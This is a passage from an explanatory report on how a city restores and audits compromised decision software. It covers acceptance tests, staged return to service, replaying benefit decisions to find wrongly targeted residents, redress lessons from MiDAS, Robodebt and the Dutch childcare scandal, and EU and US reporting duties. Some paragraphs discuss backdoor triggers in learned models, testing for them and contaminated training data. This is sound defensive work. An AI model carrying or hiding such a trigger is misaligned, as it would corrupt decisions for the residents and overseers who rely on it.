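The city also has to decide how far back to mark the records. In the earlier example, the exposure interval was between 10 and 21 days. If the city excludes only 10 days and the true figure is 21, more than half of the contaminated days stay in the training data. If it excludes 21 and the true figure is 10, it loses 11 good days, or 3 percent of a year's records. For training, the city should normally use the longer interval. Goel and colleagues' result on incomplete cleaning also supports this choice, although they studied manipulated images rather than decision logs.

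Other models may have learned from the same logs. A vendor might retrain its product on records from all its customers, which could spread one city's penalty to other cities. The city should tell the vendor which dates are affected and ask which models were trained on records from those dates.

### Acceptance tests

The city should set the conditions for returning the model to service before the repair begins, when nobody is under pressure to declare it finished. Someone who didn't do the repair should then test the model as thoroughly as they would a new one.

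| Test | Condition for passing | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Try every old route to the rule | The system refuses all of them | The known routes are closed |
| Compare every value in use with the baseline | No unexplained difference | The system is running what the city approved |
| Replay a month of calls through the restored formula | Every score matches the approved formula | The rule is right for those calls |
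| Run pairs of inputs that differ only in a known trigger | No meaningful change in any output | That trigger probably no longer works |
| Search for unknown triggers | Several separate searches find none | Easily found triggers are unlikely |
| Set off each alarm and shutdown on purpose | Each one works | The safety logic is present and connected |

The last test is easy to forget because a water plant can run normally for months without needing its alarms. The 2026 intruders disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so a day of normal pumping would not have shown that a repair was complete. With the pump under manual control, an engineer can feed the controller a false high reading and check that the alarm sounds.

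If the city tests 300 pairs for the trigger without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident that the trigger still works on fewer than 1 in 100 inputs. That applies only to inputs like those it tested. The test should count any change in the output as a failure, since unlearning may have moved the trigger's effect to a different answer.

Repeating a search for unknown triggers helps only if the simulator can reproduce them. If each search had a 74 percent chance of finding a rare but reproducible trigger, three independent searches would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. No set of tests can prove that a learned model has no backdoor, so a city that cannot accept the remaining risk should replace the model with a simpler rule that it can check in full.

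### Returning in stages

The restored dispatch system can first run in *shadow mode*, where it scores every call but dispatchers keep using the fallback. Over at least one busy night, the city compares the system's choices with those the approved formula would give. The city can then let the system rank calls in one district, and later in the whole city, with dispatchers ready to take over at each stage. NIST recommends asking the people responsible for each system to confirm that it is working normally again, and monitoring it afterwards.

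Each stage prolongs the disruption. In the example, citywide manual dispatch adds 200 minutes of waiting a day, so an extra week of caution would add 1,400. A long trial is hard to justify for a fixed formula, because continuous replay would reveal within minutes if the change came back. The city could go from shadow mode to full service in a day or two. A learned traffic controller needs longer, since no replay can rule out a backdoor that was already in the approved version. It might start at one intersection, outside the rush hour, while the others stay on a fixed timetable.

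A water utility could return its pumps to automatic control one at a time, with an operator on site to read the tank's gauge. A pump that serves a hospital should probably go last, unless the manual arrangement there is already failing.

The city should keep the fallback staffed or on call for the first few days after full service resumes. It should also watch the district's response times for several months, because a small delay can take that long to show up. If the altered rule returns, somebody still has access, and the city has to start again from the evidence.

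## Finding and correcting the decisions the changed rule made

Restoring the approved rule affects only the decisions the system makes from then on. A family whose benefit the city stopped last month still has no benefit, and investigators are still working through the list that the corrupted rule produced. The restored program has no reason to look at those cases again, so somebody has to find them. The work goes in this order:

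1. Fix the exposure interval, using the earliest start date that the evidence allows.
2. Pause any enforcement that rests on decisions from that interval.
3. Replay the logged cases under the approved rule.
4. List the decisions that differ.
5. Rank them by how much harm they are doing.
6. Notify the people affected.
7. Reverse what the city still can, and compensate for the rest.

### A month of benefit claims

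Suppose a city pays benefits on 20,000 claims. Each month, software scores every claim and sends the 1,000 highest-scoring claims to investigators. An attacker alters the scoring rule, and the exposure interval covers one monthly list.

The city should first run the altered rule on the logged claims. This should reproduce the real list of 1,000 exactly. If it doesn't, the logs are incomplete or a different version was running that day, and any later comparison would be unreliable.

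The city then runs the approved rule on the same claims. The approved rule picks 850 of the 1,000 people on the real list and 150 others, so the corrupted rule wrongly chose 150 people and missed 150. The two numbers match because the investigators had exactly 1,000 places to fill. If the rule had been to investigate every claim above a certain score, an attacker could have added people without displacing anyone.

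Fifteen percent of the people under investigation should not have been investigated. The damage looks negligible across all claims because the two rules treat 98.5 percent of them identically.

The replay has to use each claim as it stood on the day of the decision. If a claimant has since moved house or reported a new job, today's record could produce a difference unrelated to the attack. If the city lawfully changed the rule during the interval, the replay has to use the version that applied on the date of each decision.

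Having found the 150 people, the city has to decide whom to help first.

| Group | People | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly chosen, benefit stopped | 12 | Restart payments the same day and pay the arrears |
| Wrongly chosen, debt demanded | 28 | Stop collection and hold any money already taken for refund |
| Wrongly chosen, investigation still open | 60 | Close it unless there is an independent reason to continue |
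| Wrongly chosen, investigation closed without effect | 50 | Explain and apologise |
| Missed | 150 | Score the claim again with current information |

Someone wrongly chosen for investigation may still owe money. If an investigator found a genuine overpayment in 10 of the 28 debt cases, those debts are real even though the corrupted rule prompted the investigation. But other residents who were equally overpaid were not investigated, because nobody altered their scores. One reasonable compromise is to have someone new review each finding, then keep any confirmed debt and cancel any penalty. The council should settle this before the letters go out.

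Investigators should also see the list of 150 missed claims early. The attacker may have wanted to shield somebody, such as a group making false claims, and those claims would be on the list.

Errors can also carry over into later lists. Suppose a past investigation adds two points to a claim's score. The 150 wrongly chosen people then start the next month with two points they should not have, even though the rule is now correct. The city has to delete those points and rerun the selection for the later months in order.

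### When the logs are incomplete or the system uses chance

If the city kept records only of the 1,000 claims it investigated, it could recalculate their scores but would not know what score a claim needed to make the list. It also could not identify the 150 missed claims.

Smaller gaps in the records matter less if they are accidental. If a disk fault destroyed a random 5 percent of the 20,000 records, the city would expect to lose about 15 of the 300 affected claims. If the attacker chose which records to delete, all 300 could be lost. The city can ask claimants for their own letters and bank statements, but that shifts the work onto the people it wronged.

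Random selection causes a different problem. Suppose a system chooses claims to investigate at random, and the approved rule gives each claim a 5 percent chance of being chosen. An attacker raises the chance to 12.5 percent in a district with 400 claims, so the expected number of investigations there rises from 20 to 50. If the system saved the random numbers it drew, the city can repeat the selection under the approved rule and identify the people who were investigated only because of the change. Without those numbers, the city knows only that about 30 of the 50 investigations were extra, so each person investigated has roughly a 60 percent chance of being one of the 30.

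The city could then pay each of the 50 people 60 percent of the usual compensation, or treat them all as wrongly chosen and pay the full amount. At €200 a person, full payment would cost €4,000 more, which is probably less than the cost of a dispute. The city could have avoided this choice by saving the random numbers, at almost no cost.

### What correction has taken in practice

No city is publicly known to have rerun its past decisions after an attack on a targeting rule. The best evidence on redress comes from three governments whose own rules were at fault.

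Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which accused claimants of fraud without a person checking. In many cases, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that this practice accounted for 72 percent of the 6,872 reversals counted partway through the agency's review.

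Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income when it looked for overpaid social security. It wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), and some of them took their own lives.

In the Netherlands, the tax office falsely accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because officials treated dual nationality and foreign origin as signs of risk. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* puts the number of families at 26,000, but the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026).

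| | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2013 to August 2015 | 2005 to 2019 | 2015 to 2019 |
| People | 49,910 in the state's review | 43,753 recognised victims | Hundreds of thousands |
| Error rate | 85 percent of fraud findings made by computer alone | No reliable figure | No reliable figure; the method itself was unlawful |
| Money | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | €6.9 billion spent by the end of 2025 | More than A$2.4 billion |
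| Time from the end of the practice to redress | 2 years for the review, more than 8 for the settlement | 8 years, if the government meets its end-2027 target | 7 years to the latest settlement, with some payments due from mid-2028 |

#### First estimates and human checks

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) found an error rate of 85 percent among the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. The often-cited figure of 93 percent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an early look at some of the cases. In most of the reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so the original decision was often partly correct.

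The review also covered 22,589 cases that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. The agency reversed 44 percent of them. A city therefore can't assume that an official's look at the file protected a wrongly chosen person from harm.

Quick checks can also miss victims. The Dutch government gave each parent a short first assessment and later a full one. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament, reports that 14,805 parents, a third of all recognised victims, failed the first assessment but passed the second.

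#### Waiting for people to apply

All three governments relied at least partly on people coming forward, which missed some of the people affected and brought in others who were not. About 125,000 people registered for the latest Robodebt settlement, far fewer than were accused under the scheme. In the Netherlands, 69,577 people applied, roughly 26,000 more than the government recognised.

Only about 3,200 people shared Michigan's settlement, according to Bridge Michigan. One reason was a 2019 court ruling, described by Legal News, that limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Such time limits are harsher on victims of a hidden attack, who have no reason to suspect they have a claim. The city could agree to waive these limits.

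With a complete replay, the city can write to the 150 people and pay them without waiting for them to apply. It should still let others ask for a review, in case the replay missed them.

#### Standard payments and individual claims

Refunding the money is often not enough. After the first Robodebt settlement, the government refunded or cancelled invalid debts and paid about A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this payment as interest. Claimants appealed, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Under the division in a notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025), A$403.55 million of that would go to claims, or about A$3,200 per registered person.

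Claimants could choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. Individual assessment has been even slower in the Netherlands, where one commission assessing parents' additional losses would have needed at least another 10 to 20 years to finish, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The government therefore moved the parents who were waiting for that commission to other routes.

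Recognised Dutch parents receive at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average. The formula includes 25 percent of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problem lasted. A city could use the same idea with much smaller sums. If a standard payment is €200 and an individual assessment takes five hours of staff time at €50 an hour, the assessment costs €250, which is more than the payment. The city should pay the standard sum automatically and assess only those who say they lost more.

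People can also lose benefits if the welfare office counts their compensation as income. Australia is changing its laws to exempt Robodebt compensation from tax and income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. A city usually can't change such laws, so it should ask the national authorities for an exemption before it pays.

#### Too few staff and too few records

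Deadlines did not speed up the Dutch operation much. Courts ordered the recovery agency to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those dates. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* reports that in September 2026 the foundation handling many of the claims for additional losses was finishing about 300 a month and needed to finish 675. The foundation had about 7,250 open requests that summer. At 300 a month, those alone would take about two years, well past the end-2027 target.

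The records were also poor. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, calls that incorrect. She says the postal records show that the tax office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied, and that only a complete reassessment could settle each case. She has refused to order one because it would alarm parents and delay everyone else, so nobody can check the number.

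Some harm could no longer be repaired when redress began. Courts removed more than 3,500 children from homes where false accusations and repayment demands had caused financial distress, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. An estimated 5 percent have returned. Such harm is the strongest argument for pausing enforcement before the replay is finished. In the example, the city could pause all 1,000 cases on the first day, which would delay the 850 correctly chosen cases only a little.

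### How a deliberate attack would differ

Replaying MiDAS decisions under the approved rule would have found no errors, because the faulty rule was the approved one. Michigan and Australia had to accept that their method was wrong before they could correct its results, and that took years of complaints and litigation. After an attack, however, the city already has the right rule in its baseline, so it could list the affected people within days if its logs are sound.

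An attack may be much harder to notice, though. MiDAS produced tens of thousands of accusations, and its victims found lawyers and a congressman to help them, but the 150 people in the example might never learn of one another.

The attacker may also have falsified the claims data, and a replay cannot detect that. The city should therefore compare a sample of the logged inputs with employers' records before telling anyone that their case was unaffected.

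Responsibility is also less clear. A city can fairly say it was a victim of the attack, but it sent the letters and stopped the payments. Claimants shouldn't have to wait for a conviction, which may never come if the attacker is abroad.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Three laws matter most for cities in the EU and the US. In December 2026, only the first imposes a reporting duty that could apply in full to the systems described here.

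| Law | Status | Who reports | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including drinking water, waste water, transport and health | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | High-risk rules postponed to 2 December 2027 for most city uses | The provider of a high-risk system; the city must tell the provider and the authority | 15 days at most; 10 if someone died; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
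| US CIRCIA rule | Not yet in force | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, as proposed | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |

NIS2 doesn't automatically cover a city's benefits office, because each member state decides whether to include local government. It also excludes road authorities if traffic management is only a minor part of their work. An incident counts as significant if it could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. The criterion of damage to other people matters here because a corrupted targeting rule can harm many people without disrupting the service.

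The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide on public benefits, set priorities for emergency calls, or act as safety components in road traffic and water supply. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for these uses from 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, and older systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030. The duty to report incidents is in a separate chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it starts on the same dates. Once it applies, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the search for causes, which is another reason to copy the evidence before repairing anything.

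In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but its duties depend on a final rule. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still under way on 10 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

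The covered sectors include emergency services, government facilities, transport and water. A substantial loss of integrity can require a report, so an altered rule could qualify even if the service never stopped. The 2024 proposal would cover local governments that serve at least 50,000 people and water systems that serve more than 3,300. Braham, the Minnesota city of about 1,700 whose water plant stopped in July, is below both limits. Small cities can still report voluntarily.

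These deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or reasonably believes that one has occurred. That moment is hard to identify when nothing has visibly failed. A city could count from when a replay shows a difference and nobody can find an approval for it. Staff should record that time, and they can report before they know how many people the change affected, since NIS2 and the proposed CIRCIA rule both allow later updates.

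### Telling the public during an investigation

The police have little reason to object to a report to an authority, since it isn't public. They may well object to a press conference, because an employee who learns that the city has found the altered rule could wipe a laptop at home. Details that only the culprit would know also become less useful to investigators once they are public.

But silence harms the people affected. Someone who receives a false debt letter may borrow to pay it or miss the appeal deadline. If each of the 12 families without benefits is losing €250 a week, a two-week delay costs them €6,000 in total, and they may also fall behind on rent.

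The city can restart the payments immediately and tell the families, truthfully, that it selected their claims in error and is correcting this. It can explain later that somebody caused the error on purpose. If it knows of an attack, it should never blame a routine fault, because people will remember the false explanation when the city asks them to trust the restored system.

If the police ask for a delay, the city should get the request in writing, with an end date and a list of the details to withhold. How the attacker got in may need to stay secret for months, but the city can usually disclose sooner that it wrongly chose some claims during a particular month. Under NIS2, the national authority can also inform the public itself if disclosure is in the public interest, after consulting the organisation.

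Public notice is more urgent when the logs are poor or missing, because the city then needs residents to come forward, and they can't do that until they know what happened. If the city can identify all 150 people from its logs, it can write to them before announcing the attack.
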